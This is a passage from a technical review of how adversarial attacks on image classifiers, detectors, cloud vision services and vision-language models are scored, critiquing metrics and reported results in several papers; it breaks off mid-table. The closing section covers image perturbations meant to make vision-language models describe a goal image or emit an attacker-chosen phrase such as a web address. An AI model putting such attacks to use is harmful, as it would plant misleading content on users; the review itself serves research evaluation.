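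They also warn that one attack may transfer better than another just because it changes the image more. To compare attacks, they ran each one, clipped the results to a series of budgets from 0 to 150, and rounded the values to whole numbers, as ordinary image files require. They added SSIM, a score of how similar two images look, because equal budgets don't guarantee equally visible changes.

### Budgets on resized images

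Budgets are harder to compare across targets with different image sizes. Zhang and colleagues' targets range from CIFAR, at 32 by 32 pixels, to birds, cars and aircraft, at 448 by 448. A budget of 10 lets each value change by up to 10 at either size, but the larger images have 196 times as many values, so the largest allowed perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 550 on the small images and 7,760 on the large ones.

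The number of values in an image also affects how an attack compares with noise. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model with equal weights, the best attack would have 55 times the effect of random changes at the smaller size and 776 times at the larger. Real networks won't match these figures closely, but the figures give some reason to expect a wider gap on larger images, even if the attack itself is no better.

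Resizing can distort the comparison further. Suppose an experimenter enlarges a CIFAR image to 224 by 224 pixels, perturbs it and shrinks it back for the target. If the shrinking step averages each block of 49 pixels into one, independent random changes of ±10 fall to about 1.4, while a smooth pattern can keep nearly its full strength. The attack would have a large excess over noise mainly because averaging had weakened the noise. Perturbing the small image first and enlarging it afterwards instead turns each random change into a patch several pixels wide. To avoid both problems, the experimenter can apply the budget and the noise control at the size the target receives.

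Zhang and colleagues found that pixel values vary about twice as much in ImageNet as in SVHN, so a budget of 10 is about twice as large relative to the normal variation in SVHN's house-number images. However, their SVHN target model lost little accuracy.

### How much the ChexNet result supports

Naseer and colleagues argue that beating noise is a real finding because the attacker has no access to the target, its label space or its training data. All three generators beat noise on all three targets at all three budgets, for a total of 27 comparisons. It was not obvious in advance that a network trained to diagnose pneumonia could help disrupt a classifier of animals and objects. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* also thought the demonstration added to the known "intriguing properties" of neural networks.

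The paper's description of the rates as "much higher" than noise fits the comics generator on every target and the X-ray generator on VGG-19. For the X-ray generator on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 at a budget of 10, the excess was under 4 points, which is too small for that description and might disappear with a matched control.

Zhang and colleagues later called the attack's cross-domain strength "still moderate". They were introducing a competing method, but the judgement seems fair for budgets of 10 and 16. They also suspected that training a generator on small datasets limits how well it works in other domains.

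They also tried the attack with another foreign source, a bird classifier, and trained the generator on fewer than 6,000 bird photographs. At a budget of 10, the average accuracy of seven ImageNet networks fell from 74.17% to 50.99%. This 23-point drop had no noise control, but Gaussian noise at the same budget lowered the accuracy of Naseer and colleagues' three targets by only about 4 to 8 points, so the attack probably caused most of the drop. The attack worked better with bird photographs than with X-rays.

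## Detection and segmentation scores

Object detectors and segmentation models, which label every pixel, don't give a single answer per image, so researchers can't just count how often an attack changes the answer. They usually report the standard score for the task, which is mean average precision (mAP) for detection and mean intersection over union (mIoU) for segmentation. Both scores compare the model's output with boxes or outlines people have drawn on the images.

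### From a list of boxes to average precision

Average precision (AP) covers one class at a time. For dogs, the calculation goes like this:

1. Collect the "dog" boxes from all the test images into one list and sort them by confidence, highest first.
2. Go down the list and compare each box with the true dog boxes in its image. A box is correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, and no earlier box has already matched that dog. Any other box is a false positive, including a second box around the same dog.
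3. After each box, work out the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of all true dogs found so far).
4. Plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve. Many versions first raise each precision value to the highest value at the same or greater recall, which removes dips in the curve.

The mAP is the mean of these areas over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

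The threshold makes matching all-or-nothing. Suppose a dog's true box is 100 pixels wide and the detector draws a box of the same size 30 pixels too far to the right. The IoU is 0.54, so the box counts as correct. At 35 pixels the IoU is 0.48, so the box counts as a false positive and the dog counts as missed.

Papers define AP and mAP differently. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) averages the precision at equally spaced recall levels and then takes the mean over classes. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "AP" for a score that already averages over classes and reserves "mAP" for the average over several IoU thresholds. The average over thresholds is usually lower because it includes thresholds that few boxes reach, so an mAP means little unless the IoU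 threshold or thresholds are stated.

### Three extra boxes or one missing dog

Suppose the test set is a single photograph of two dogs, and the detector finds both and nothing else. Its AP is 1.

One attack makes the detector add three false "dog" boxes, all with higher confidence than the two correct ones. The precision is 0 after each of the first three boxes, 1/4 after the fourth and 2/5 after the fifth, when recall reaches 1. The highest precision at or above any level of recall is therefore 0.4, so the interpolated AP is 0.4.

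Another attack hides one of the two dogs and adds no boxes. The remaining box is correct, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5. The detector never finds the other dog, so recall goes no higher and the AP is 0.5. This attack therefore scores as weaker than the one that hid no dogs.

The result depends on how the boxes rank by confidence. If the false boxes all had lower confidence than both correct ones, the AP would still be 1, even with three hundred false boxes instead of three. AP can also stay the same when an attack does serious damage. If an attack lowers the confidence of both correct boxes from 0.9 to 0.3 and adds no others, their order doesn't change, so neither does the AP, provided the evaluation keeps low-confidence boxes. But a system that ignores boxes below 0.5 would no longer detect any dogs.

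AP pools the boxes from all images, so a fall from 1 to 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the attack succeeded on half the images. Suppose an attack hides 100 of the 200 people in a set of 100 photographs, each showing two people. If the detector adds no false boxes, AP is 0.5 whether the attack hides one person in every photograph or both people in half of them. The share of photographs with a missed person, however, is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

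### Mean IoU for segmentation

For segmentation, the evaluator counts pixels across all the test images. The IoU for "cat" is the number of pixels labeled cat in both the prediction and the annotation, divided by the number labeled cat in at least one. The mIoU is the mean IoU over classes, often with the background included as a class.

Suppose a cat covers 1,000 of an image's 10,000 pixels. If an attack makes the model label the whole image as background, 90% of the pixels are still correct. The IoU is 90% for the background and 0% for the cat, so the mIoU is 45%. If the attack instead makes the model label 1,000 background pixels as cat and the cat's own pixels stay correct, the same number of pixels are wrong, but the IoU is 88.9% for the background and 50% for the cat, so the mIoU is 69.4%.

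In this example, hiding lowers the score more than inventing does, the reverse of the two-dog result. An mIoU of 45% also doesn't mean that the attack failed on 45% of images or pixels. As with AP, a lower score shows only that the output agrees less well with the annotations.

### Dispersion Reduction on annotated images

Dispersion Reduction, the cross-task attack of Lu and colleagues, perturbs an image to lower the standard deviation of the values in a middle layer of the source model. This requires no label and no task-specific loss. Lu and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers as source models (VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) and a perturbation budget of 16.

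The detectors were YOLOv3, RetinaNet, SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. Lu and colleagues name three segmentation models, DeepLabv3+, DeepLabv3 and FCN, but their tables report only the last two. They took 1,000 validation images from each of two annotated datasets, COCO and PASCAL VOC. (They also tested unannotated photographs and Google's vision service, using each target's output on the clean image as the truth.)

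COCO has 80 object classes. VOC has 20, all with counterparts in COCO. When a model was trained on one dataset's labels and the images had the other's, Lu and colleagues scored only the 20 shared classes. This is sensible because VOC's annotators didn't label giraffes, so a correct "giraffe" box would otherwise count as a false positive.

The restriction also hides some errors. Suppose the attack makes a COCO detector label a VOC dog as "giraffe". The score counts the dog as missed but ignores the "giraffe" box. If the new label is "cat", which both datasets have, the box also counts as a false positive for cats. False detections in the other 60 classes don't lower the score. All five detectors had learned COCO's labels, so the restriction applied to their scores on VOC images. Their COCO and VOC scores therefore cover different classes as well as different images, and one shouldn't read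 the gap between them as a difference in transfer.

Averaged over sources, detectors and datasets, mAP was 12.8 after Dispersion Reduction and 16.7 after the best baseline, TI-DIM, which varies the image during the attack so that the perturbation depends less on the source model. For segmentation, average mIoU was 20.0 after Dispersion Reduction and 25.9 after the best baseline, DIM. Dispersion Reduction's average is about 23% lower than the best baseline's in each case. The introduction to the 2019 preprint claims 52% lower mAP and 31% lower mIoU than the best baseline, which these averages do not support.

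Even the 3.9-point lead in detection is partly due to settings. Lu and colleagues ran each rival attack twice, once with its usual settings and once with the larger steps and 100 iterations they used for their own attack. The rivals' averages combine both runs. With only the matched runs, TI-DIM averages 14.7, and the lead is about 2 points. The segmentation averages mix settings in the same way.

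The next table gives some of the detection scores on COCO images, with VGG-16 as the source. Lower scores mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | Step size | Iterations | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 20 | 33.5 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| PGD | 4 | 100 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| TI-DIM | 4 | 100 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
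| Dispersion Reduction | 4 | 100 | 19.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Changing only PGD's step size and number of iterations lowered YOLOv3's score under attack from 33.5 to 21.6, a drop three times the size of the headline lead. Dispersion Reduction's lead over PGD on that detector shrinks from 13.7 points with PGD's usual settings to 1.8 points with matched settings.

Dispersion Reduction seems to be the better attack on four of the five detectors. It left the detector with the lowest mAP in 25 of the 30 combinations of source, detector and dataset, and all five exceptions were on YOLOv3. With matched settings, mAP on YOLOv3 averages 30.2 under TI-DIM and 32.3 under Dispersion Reduction. On the other four detectors, it averages 10.8 under TI-DIM and 7.9 under Dispersion Reduction.

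### Missing clean scores

Lu and colleagues report no clean mAP or mIoU with these results, so readers can compare attacks on the same detector and images but can't tell how far any score fell. The difference between YOLOv3's 19.8 and Faster R-CNN's 2.5 might reflect very different drops, or partly different starting points. They also report no noise control.

In *Regional Homogeneity*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) ran a smaller cross-task test and did report the clean score. They made perturbations on a segmentation model and tested them on a Faster R-CNN detector, whose clean mAP was 69.2. Their own attack, a single striped pattern for all images, lowered it to 31.6, a fall of 37.6 points, or 54%. Three rival attacks lowered it to between 36.2 and 43.1. With the clean score included, readers can see that every attack did substantial damage and that the strongest still left nearly half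 the score.

Chow and colleagues also give clean scores when they test transfer between detectors. An attack made on one version of YOLOv3 lowered mAP from 71.84 to 60.13 on another version and from 67.37 to 55.57 on Faster R-CNN. The drops are almost the same, 11.7 and 11.8 points, though the scores after the attack would by themselves make Faster R-CNN look more vulnerable.

### Objects that vanish, appear or change label

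A low mAP doesn't show which kind of error an attack caused. Chow and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 directly in several ways, each designed to cause a particular error. Its clean mAP on VOC was 83.43. An attack that made the detector miss objects lowered this to 0.32, and one that made it report nonexistent objects lowered it to 0.25. Two attacks that changed the labels of detected objects lowered it to 3.15 and 2.80. These scores are all close to zero, but a driver would care a great deal whether the detector missed everything, reported cars that weren't there or labeled a stop sign as an umbrella.

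Chow and colleagues therefore define a separate success rate for each kind of error, taking the boxes on the clean image as their reference:

- For vanished objects, it is the share of boxes on clean images that no box on the perturbed image overlaps by at least a chosen IoU. The class of the new box doesn't matter.
- For invented objects, it is the share of images on which the detector returns more boxes than before.
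- For mislabelled objects, it is the share of boxes on clean images that a box on the perturbed image overlaps sufficiently, with the label that the attacker chose.

Here are the same measures for the photograph of two dogs, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 and "cat" as the chosen label. When one box shrinks, the example assumes that box has lower confidence than the other.

| What the attack does | AP for dogs | Vanished | More boxes than before? | Labelled "cat" |
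|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds three confident false boxes | 0.4 | 0 of 2 | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| Hides one dog | 0.5 | 1 of 2 | No | 0 of 2 |
| Changes one dog's label to "cat" | 0.5 | 0 of 2 | No | 1 of 2 |
| Shrinks one dog's box to an IoU of 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 | No | 0 of 2 |

AP is 0.5 whether the attack hides a dog, changes its label or shrinks its box. The object-level rates distinguish the changed label from the other two, but they are the same for the hidden dog and the shrunken box, even though the shrunken box covers nearly half the dog.

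The rate for invented objects is crude because one extra box in an image counts as much as a hundred, and an attack that hides two real objects while inventing two false ones scores zero. It is also a fraction of images, while the other two rates are fractions of objects, so the three can't be added or averaged.

The kind of error may also change when an attack transfers. In one example, Chow and colleagues perturbed a photograph so that one SSD detector labelled a person and a bicycle as buses. A second SSD detector, with a different input resolution, instead detected extra objects that weren't there. Judged by the mislabelling rate, the attack would fail on the second detector even though it clearly disrupted it. For untargeted transfer, it makes sense to report all three rates.

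Other papers count whole images. Nguyen and colleagues list a "fooling ratio", the share of images that the attack fools, and point out that "fooling" needs a definition. They cite one attack whose evaluation counts an image as fooled only if the detector returns no boxes. By that definition, the ratio for the 100 photographs with two people each is 0% if the attack hides one person in every photograph and 50% if it hides both people in half of them.

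An "attack success rate" may be a rescaled mAP. In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) leave the objects in an image untouched and replace everything around them with an adversarial pattern. The effect was largest on the detector YOLOv5x, whose mAP fell from 0.689 to 0.261, a reported decrease of 62.1%. They plot their mAP results as an "attack successful rate", apparently meaning this relative decrease.

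A relative fall in mAP is a good measure, but calling it a success rate can make readers think that the attack hid 62.1% of the objects or fooled the detector on 62.1% of the images. By the same calculation, the attack that added three boxes to the photograph of two dogs has a "success rate" of 60%, even though it hid neither dog.

The 62.1% also comes from a pattern made on YOLOv5x itself. A pattern made on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv5x's mAP to 0.528, a relative fall of 23%. A background of random noise lowered it to 0.593, a fall of 14%, so replacing the background with anything unusual may account for more than half of the transferred attack's effect.

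### When the detector still sees the person

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that mAP exaggerates the danger of attacks on pedestrian detectors. They study adversarial patches, which cover part of each person with a conspicuous pattern instead of changing every pixel slightly. The source and target models are both detectors, so the attack is not cross-task, but the argument about scoring applies to any attack on a detector.

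Cao and colleagues describe two ways for mAP to fall while the detector still detects the person. In one, the patch breaks a single box into several, perhaps one around the head and another around the legs. If none reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the full-length box, the evaluation records several false positives and a missed person. In the other, the detector draws one box that is too small. A box around the top 45% of a person, with the correct width, has an IoU of 0.45, so it counts as a false positive. They argue that a car would still slow down or stop in both cases.

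The usual object-level success rate has the same problem, because it relies on the same threshold. They propose a "practical attack success rate" with a stricter rule for each person and a different way of counting:

- An attack hides a person only if no predicted box touches that person's box at all, so that the IoU with every predicted box is exactly zero.
- An attack succeeds on an image if it hides at least one person there.

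The success rate is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, among those in which the detector found a person before the attack. The detections on the clean images again serve as ground truth.

The next table gives results for four patches on two target detectors, averaged over eight datasets. Random is a patch of random noise, AdvTshirt and T-SEA are earlier attacks, and P3A is the attack Cao and colleagues introduce. "People missed" is the share of people with no matching box at an IoU of 0.5. The three adversarial patches were made using a different detector, YOLOv2.

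| Target | Patch | mAP | People missed | Practical success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Random | 87.61 | 12.09% | 16.99% |
| YOLOv3 | AdvTshirt | 66.76 | 32.57% | 39.76% |
| YOLOv3 | T-SEA | 32.22 | 52.28% | 36.16% |
| YOLOv3 | P3A | 16.45 | 67.40% | 50.24% |
| Faster R-CNN | Random | 82.50 | 17.04% | 23.07% |
| Faster R-CNN | AdvTshirt | 62.86 | 36.50% | 44.91% |
| Faster R-CNN | T-SEA | 53.39 | 32.41% | 26.03% |
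| Faster R-CNN | P3A | 27.00 | 52.55% | 47.46% |

On YOLOv3, mAP under T-SEA is less than half of what it is under AdvTshirt, yet T-SEA has a slightly lower practical success rate. On Faster R-CNN, mAP is 29 points lower with T-SEA than with the random patch, but the practical success rate is only 3 points higher, so T-SEA is little better than a patch of noise at making a person disappear completely.

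These comparisons support the critique whether or not P3A is the best attack. The new measure suits P3A because Cao and colleagues trained it to reduce overlap as well as confidence, but the measure doesn't always favour P3A. On INRIA, a dataset of ordinary photographs of pedestrians, P3A patches made on YOLOv5 reduced average mAP to 34.16, compared with 55.73 for T-SEA patches, but P3A's practical success rate was lower, at 21.65% against 28.41%.

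The practical rate is often higher than the share of people missed, despite its strict overlap rule, because one hidden person is enough for a whole image to count as a success. If a patch hides each person independently with a probability of 5%, it succeeds on 5% of images with one person and 40% of images with ten. This probably helps explain how a random patch can reach 23%. It also makes rates hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of people per image.

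Cao and colleagues change the overlap rule and the unit of counting together, which makes the effect of the overlap rule hard to judge. Reporting the share of people whom no box touches would have helped. The T-SEA result on YOLOv3 suggests that overlap matters a good deal. At the usual threshold, T-SEA removes the match for 52% of people, but only 36% of images contain someone whom no box touches. Unless the people whom no box touches were concentrated in crowded images, many of the people who lost their match must still have had a box on them.

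### Does a sliver of overlap count as detection?

The practical rate can be criticised for treating any contact between boxes as detection. Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian whose box is 100 pixels wide, and the box of an equally large neighbour covers a 5-pixel-wide strip of it. The IoU is under 3% and no box describes the hidden pedestrian, but the rule counts the attack as a failure. The formula as written also doesn't require the touching box to be labelled "person", so a box around a parked car could have the same effect. The rule may therefore miss some of the most dangerous cases in busy streets.

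Cao and colleagues reply that a small overlap may still give the car a weak cue and make it drive cautiously, whereas with no overlap it may not detect anyone. To support a zero-tolerance approach, they also cite FMVSS 127, a US standard for automatic emergency braking that requires cars to pass every mandated test, along with European and United Nations protocols.

The regulatory argument is a good reason to count an image when the detector misses even one person, but it doesn't support the overlap rule. A braking test checks what the car does, so a car that hits a pedestrian after detecting only an elbow has failed. Zero tolerance seems to favour treating doubtful detections as failures, but the practical rate does the opposite. A box that is much too small could also cause a system that estimates distance from box size to overestimate how far away the person is, so the car might brake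 too late.

Neither threshold is based on evidence about driving. An IoU of 0.5 is a convention for judging how well a detector places its boxes, and it counts some visible people as missing, while a threshold of zero can credit the detector with people it missed. Reporting the share of people whose best-matching "person" box falls below each of several thresholds, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, would show how much a result depends on the choice. Requiring each box to match only one person would also stop a neighbour's box from counting twice.

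Cao and colleagues' road test avoids some of these problems. They filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards one person with a printed patch on the chest, and recorded the longest unbroken period in which the detector missed the person entirely. This was 2.30 seconds with P3A and 0.40 seconds or less with three earlier patches. Because there was only one pedestrian in the scene, no neighbour's box could interfere, and a gap of over two seconds is easier to interpret than a percentage of images. But the test involved only one person, who was standing still, and it didn't measure whether a car would have braked.

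## Scoring against the target's own output on clean images

Researchers often test attacks on images that have no boxes or outlines to score against, or on commercial services that use their own labels. They can then treat the target's output on the clean image as the truth and measure how much the output changes on the perturbed image. This self-referenced score is always 100 on clean images, because it compares the target's clean output with itself.

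For a target that gives one label per image, self-referenced accuracy is the share of images with f_t(x') = f_t(x), which is 100% minus the fooling rate. The attack in the earlier example changed the labels of 26% of the 1,000 images, so self-referenced accuracy falls from 100% to 74%, while true accuracy falls only from 80% to 67%. The drop in self-referenced accuracy includes the 20 images on which the attack corrected a mistake.

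The same thing can happen with detectors. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs. On the clean image, the detector finds one of them and, with lower confidence, labels a cushion "dog". On the perturbed image, it finds both dogs and no longer labels the cushion. Average precision rises from 0.5 to 1 when measured against the real dogs, but falls from 1 to 0.5 when measured against the detector's own clean output, because the cushion detection is missing and the second dog counts as a false positive.

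The experimenter must also decide which of the target's boxes on clean images to treat as ground truth. Many detectors return a large number of low-confidence boxes. If all of them count, an attack can lower the score by removing boxes that no application would have used.

### Dispersion Reduction on ImageNet photographs

Lu and colleagues used self-referenced scores to test Dispersion Reduction on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, because not all of them had true boxes or pixel labels. They don't state a confidence cutoff for the boxes predicted on clean images. The next table compares the average detection scores from this test with those on annotated images. As before, the matched averages include only the runs in which TI-DIM, the best competing attack, used Dispersion Reduction's settings.

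| | Annotated images (mAP) | ImageNet (self-referenced mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Not reported | 100 by construction |
| TI-DIM, both settings | 16.7 | 11.2 |
| TI-DIM, matched settings | 14.7 | 9.5 |
| Dispersion Reduction | 12.8 | 7.4 |

Dispersion Reduction leads TI-DIM by about 2 points in both columns once the settings match. It also had the lowest score in 17 of 21 source-target combinations on ImageNet, including segmentation, and in 36 of 42 on annotated images. Using the clean output as truth therefore seems to have barely affected the ranking. These attacks removed most of the detectors' original boxes, so it mattered less whether some of those boxes were wrong. The lower scores on ImageNet don't mean that the attacks worked better there, because both the images and the standard of truth differ.

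The ImageNet averages come closest to explaining the "52% lower mAP" in the paper's introduction, but Dispersion Reduction's 7.4 is only 34% lower than TI-DIM's 11.2. Dividing the gap by 7.4 instead of 11.2 gives 51%, which is how much higher TI-DIM's score was. The same calculation gives 28% to 30% for segmentation, close to the claimed 31%, so a wrong denominator may explain both claims. Some individual results do show a 52% reduction, but no average in the paper shows one that large. For example, with ResNet-152 as the source, Faster R-CNN scored 1.3 after Dispersion Reduction and 2.7 after the best rival attack.

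### Four functions of Google Cloud Vision

Lu and colleagues also tested the attack on Google Cloud Vision, using 100 images from each dataset because Google charges for queries. The next table gives the results with VGG-16 as the source and a budget of 16. MI-FGSM carries momentum from one attack step to the next, and DIM also randomly transforms the image. Lower scores mean stronger attacks.

| Function | Images | Score | MI-FGSM | DIM | Dispersion Reduction |
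|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | ImageNet | Accuracy of the top label | 41% | 39% | 23% |
| Objects | ImageNet | mAP | 42.6 | 36.5 | 32.9 |
| SafeSearch | Pornographic pictures | Accuracy in flagging adult content | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| Text | COCO-Text | Average precision of text boxes | 38.2 | 29.9 | 20.9 |
| Text | COCO-Text | Words recognised correctly | 15.9% | 16.1% | 4.1% |

Google's top label stayed the same for 23 of the 100 ImageNet photographs, a fooling rate of 77%. With so few images, the 95% sampling interval for the 23% is about 16% to 32%. The lead over DIM is 16 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if the two results are treated as independent. Since both attacks used the same photographs, comparing them image by image would probably be more precise. The rival attacks ran for only 20 steps, so part of the lead may again come from the settings.

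Lu and colleagues explain that they couldn't measure Google's clean performance because its labels don't match those of the datasets. The 82.5% for Labels in their table's "baseline" row is a published state-of-the-art result included for reference, not Google's score. Subtracting 23% from it would give a drop of 59.5 points, but the drop measured against Google's own output on clean images is 77 points.

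The explanation is convincing for Labels and Objects but less so for the other two functions. Lu and colleagues knew that the SafeSearch pictures were pornographic, so they could have counted how many clean ones Google flagged. COCO-Text includes transcriptions of the words in its images, and a word such as "STOP" is the same in any label space. In both cases, scoring Google's output on the clean images against these known answers would have shown how many mistakes it made before the attack.

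Comparing only the top label also exaggerates the effect on a service that returns several. Mao and colleagues describe a baseball photograph that Amazon's service labelled "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. A small change could put "sphere" first, and a self-referenced top-label score would count that as a successful attack even if the service still returned "baseball". Lu and colleagues report no noise control for the Google test, so we don't know how many of the 77 changes were of this kind.

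### Matching a service's labels to ImageNet's

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao and colleagues instead translated each service's labels by hand and then scored the answers against the true classes. They tested Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud.

They describe two obstacles, label inconsistency and multiple predictions. Labels are inconsistent when a service returns a narrower or broader label than the local class, such as "gun" for "weapon" or "sport" for "baseball". A service also returns a set P of labels l, each with a confidence s, and the right label may have a high confidence without ranking near the top.

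For each local class c, they therefore went through a service's responses to clean photographs and listed the labels they considered acceptable, M_c. They also set a confidence threshold σ for each service. A class c matches a response if

P contains a pair (l, s) with l in M_c and s > σ.

This gives two success rates:

- misclassification rate = images whose true class does not match the response / all perturbed images sent
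- matching rate = images for which the source model's wrong label matches the response / all perturbed images sent

The experiment used 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and 180 combinations of source model, training method and attack, producing 36,000 perturbed images. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives average rates over the 162 combinations that used ResNet source models, along with a test of random patterns.

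| Service | Threshold σ | Misclassification rate | Matching rate | Misclassification rate, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 10% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

On Aliyun, the matching rate is higher than the misclassification rate. This is possible because one response can contain both the true label and the wrong one. For at least 3.3% of the images, the attack must have added the wrong label without removing the true one.

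The random patterns moved every pixel value up or down by the full budget. Mao and colleagues kept drawing new patterns until one fooled the source model or they had tried 1,000. These patterns caused more errors than the average attack on all four services. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the attacks, since several of them look for the smallest change that works and so use less energy. Mao and colleagues conclude that the energy of a perturbation matters more for transfer than its largest change. The result also makes a misclassification rate of 20% or 30% at this budget weak evidence that an attack gained anything useful from its source model.

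The thresholds differ because Google and AWS give most of their labels high confidence, while Baidu and Aliyun give many of theirs low confidence. A higher threshold raises the misclassification rate and lowers the matching rate. If the confidence for "dog" falls from 55% to 48%, the image counts as misclassified at a threshold of 50%, even if "dog" is still the top label. The misclassification rate also includes any clean photographs the service already got wrong. Mao and colleagues warn against using these rates to compare the services' robustness in general.

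A second task, recognising the gender of faces, avoided the translation problem because source and target had the same two labels. The three services that offer this function labelled an average of 2.8% to 8.2% of perturbed female faces as male, and 3.6% to 11.7% of perturbed male faces as female.

### How broad a match to accept

The choice of acceptable labels can greatly change the misclassification rate. Suppose an experimenter sends 100 perturbed photographs of baseballs to a service. It returns "baseball" for 50, "ball" but not "baseball" for 20, only "sports" for 15, and nothing related for the other 15. The misclassification rate is 50% if the experimenter accepts only "baseball", 30% if "ball" also counts, and 15% if "sports" counts too.

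Broader lists raise the matching rate while lowering the misclassification rate. If an attack makes the source model mistake a racket for a baseball, accepting "sports" as a match makes it much more likely that the service's output will count as a match, perhaps even for the clean photograph. Mao and colleagues state that, in general, a list that omits acceptable labels overstates misclassification and understates matching, while a list that includes unacceptable ones does the reverse.

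Some of Mao and colleagues' lists were too broad, including one that accepted "sports" for "baseball". They argue that this did little harm, because most misclassification rates were still substantial and all the matching rates were small. The argument works for misclassification, since stricter lists would only have raised the rates, but it is less convincing for matching. Broad lists inflate the matching rates, and Mao and colleagues use the fact that those rates are positive to dispute the earlier finding that targeted attacks almost never transfer. Counting how often the responses to the clean photographs already matched the wrong label would be a useful check.

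The scoring may also be biased in the other direction. Mao and colleagues built the lists from responses to clean photographs, so a correct synonym that appears only after perturbation would count as an error.

### Targets that answer in sentences

Vision-language models, which take an image and reply in text, have no fixed list of labels to translate. The source models in recent attacks often have none either, because they are image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. The attacker typically chooses a goal image and perturbs a different photograph until several encoders represent the two similarly. The attack succeeds if the target model then describes the perturbed photograph as if it were the goal image.

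Scoring is simpler when the target answers questions with known answers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attacks question-answering systems that differ only in their image encoder and compares their replies with the reference answers. It uses only questions that every system being compared answered correctly on the clean image. Captions have no single correct wording, so researchers have to decide how similar two captions must be to count as a match.

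*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) uses two methods that later papers have adopted. In keyword matching, GPT-4o checks whether the caption of the perturbed image contains keywords assigned to the goal image. Separate success rates are reported for matching at least one keyword, more than half, and all of them. In the other method, the target model captions both the perturbed image and the goal image, a judging model rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.3. This method is also self-referenced, because it treats the target's own caption of the goal image as correct. If the target misdescribes the goal image, the attack has to reproduce the mistake.

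The next table compares scoring methods for one attack from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), with 100 images per target. Three people judged each reply without seeing the judging model's decision, and the human column gives the majority verdict.

| Target | Judged similarity at least 0.3 | Human verdict | At least one keyword | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 92% | 88% | 35% | 19% |
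| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 79% | 81% | 26% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 62% | 73% | 24% | 10% |

The judging model agreed with the human majority on 93.7% of individual replies, which supports the 0.3 threshold in this experiment. Rewording the request for a caption changed the success rates by at most 3 points, but changing the threshold has a far larger effect. For a stronger version of the attack, success on GPT-5 falls from 97% at a threshold of 0.3 to 69% at 0.5, 45% at 0.7 and 28% at 0.8. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it falls from 70% at 0.3 to 31% at 0.5.

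Thresholds vary between papers. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) requires a rating of at least 0.5. Its instructions to the judging model describe ratings between 0.3 and 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", so the lower threshold would count captions that share only a general theme.

### Two judges and one set of captions

Shahgir and colleagues also show how much the choice of judging model can matter. Their method, SPARK, trains a generator to supply the starting pattern for an existing attack, replacing the usual random noise. Two models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra, rated the same 36,000 caption pairs with the same instructions and a threshold of 0.5. Each cell gives the success rate without SPARK and then with it.

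| Test images and target | Judged by Qwen3.8-27B | Judged by GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average of six targets | 72.6%, 76.2% | 82.4%, 85.3% |
| ObjectNet, average of six targets | 53.6%, 59.6% | 68.6%, 73.0% |
| ObjectNet, Gemma 4 12B only | 62.9%, 70.3% | 81.0%, 83.7% |

Changing the judge raised the original attack's average success rate by 9.8 points on ImageNet and 15 on ObjectNet, while SPARK raised it by at most about 6 points on either dataset. A paper that used GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge could therefore appear to have a much better attack than one that used Qwen, even if their images were identical.

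The judge also affects how large the improvement looks. On Gemma 4 12B, SPARK's gain on ObjectNet is 7.4 points with one judge and 2.7 with the other. The two judges' ratings were closely correlated (0.937), but GPT-6.1 Terra's were 0.116 higher on average. Shahgir and colleagues explain that the more lenient judge already counted most pairs as successes, which left fewer failures for SPARK to convert. Under both judges, SPARK raised the average rating by nearly the same amount and improved the success rate on all six targets, so the conclusion that it helps is much more reliable than any estimate of how much.

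Scoring with keywords instead of a judge can also affect how attacks rank. The attack in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the best keyword scores on three of four targets, but is only comparable to an earlier attack on Llama 4 Maverick.

### A changed reply or the attacker's reply

Some studies compare a model's reply to the perturbed image with its reply to the clean one, as a fooling rate does with labels. The result can differ greatly from a count of replies that contain what the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao (2026) measured both in *VisInject*, on 6,615 pairs of replies from four open models. The attacker's goal each time was to make the model output a chosen phrase, such as a web address.

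| Criterion | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
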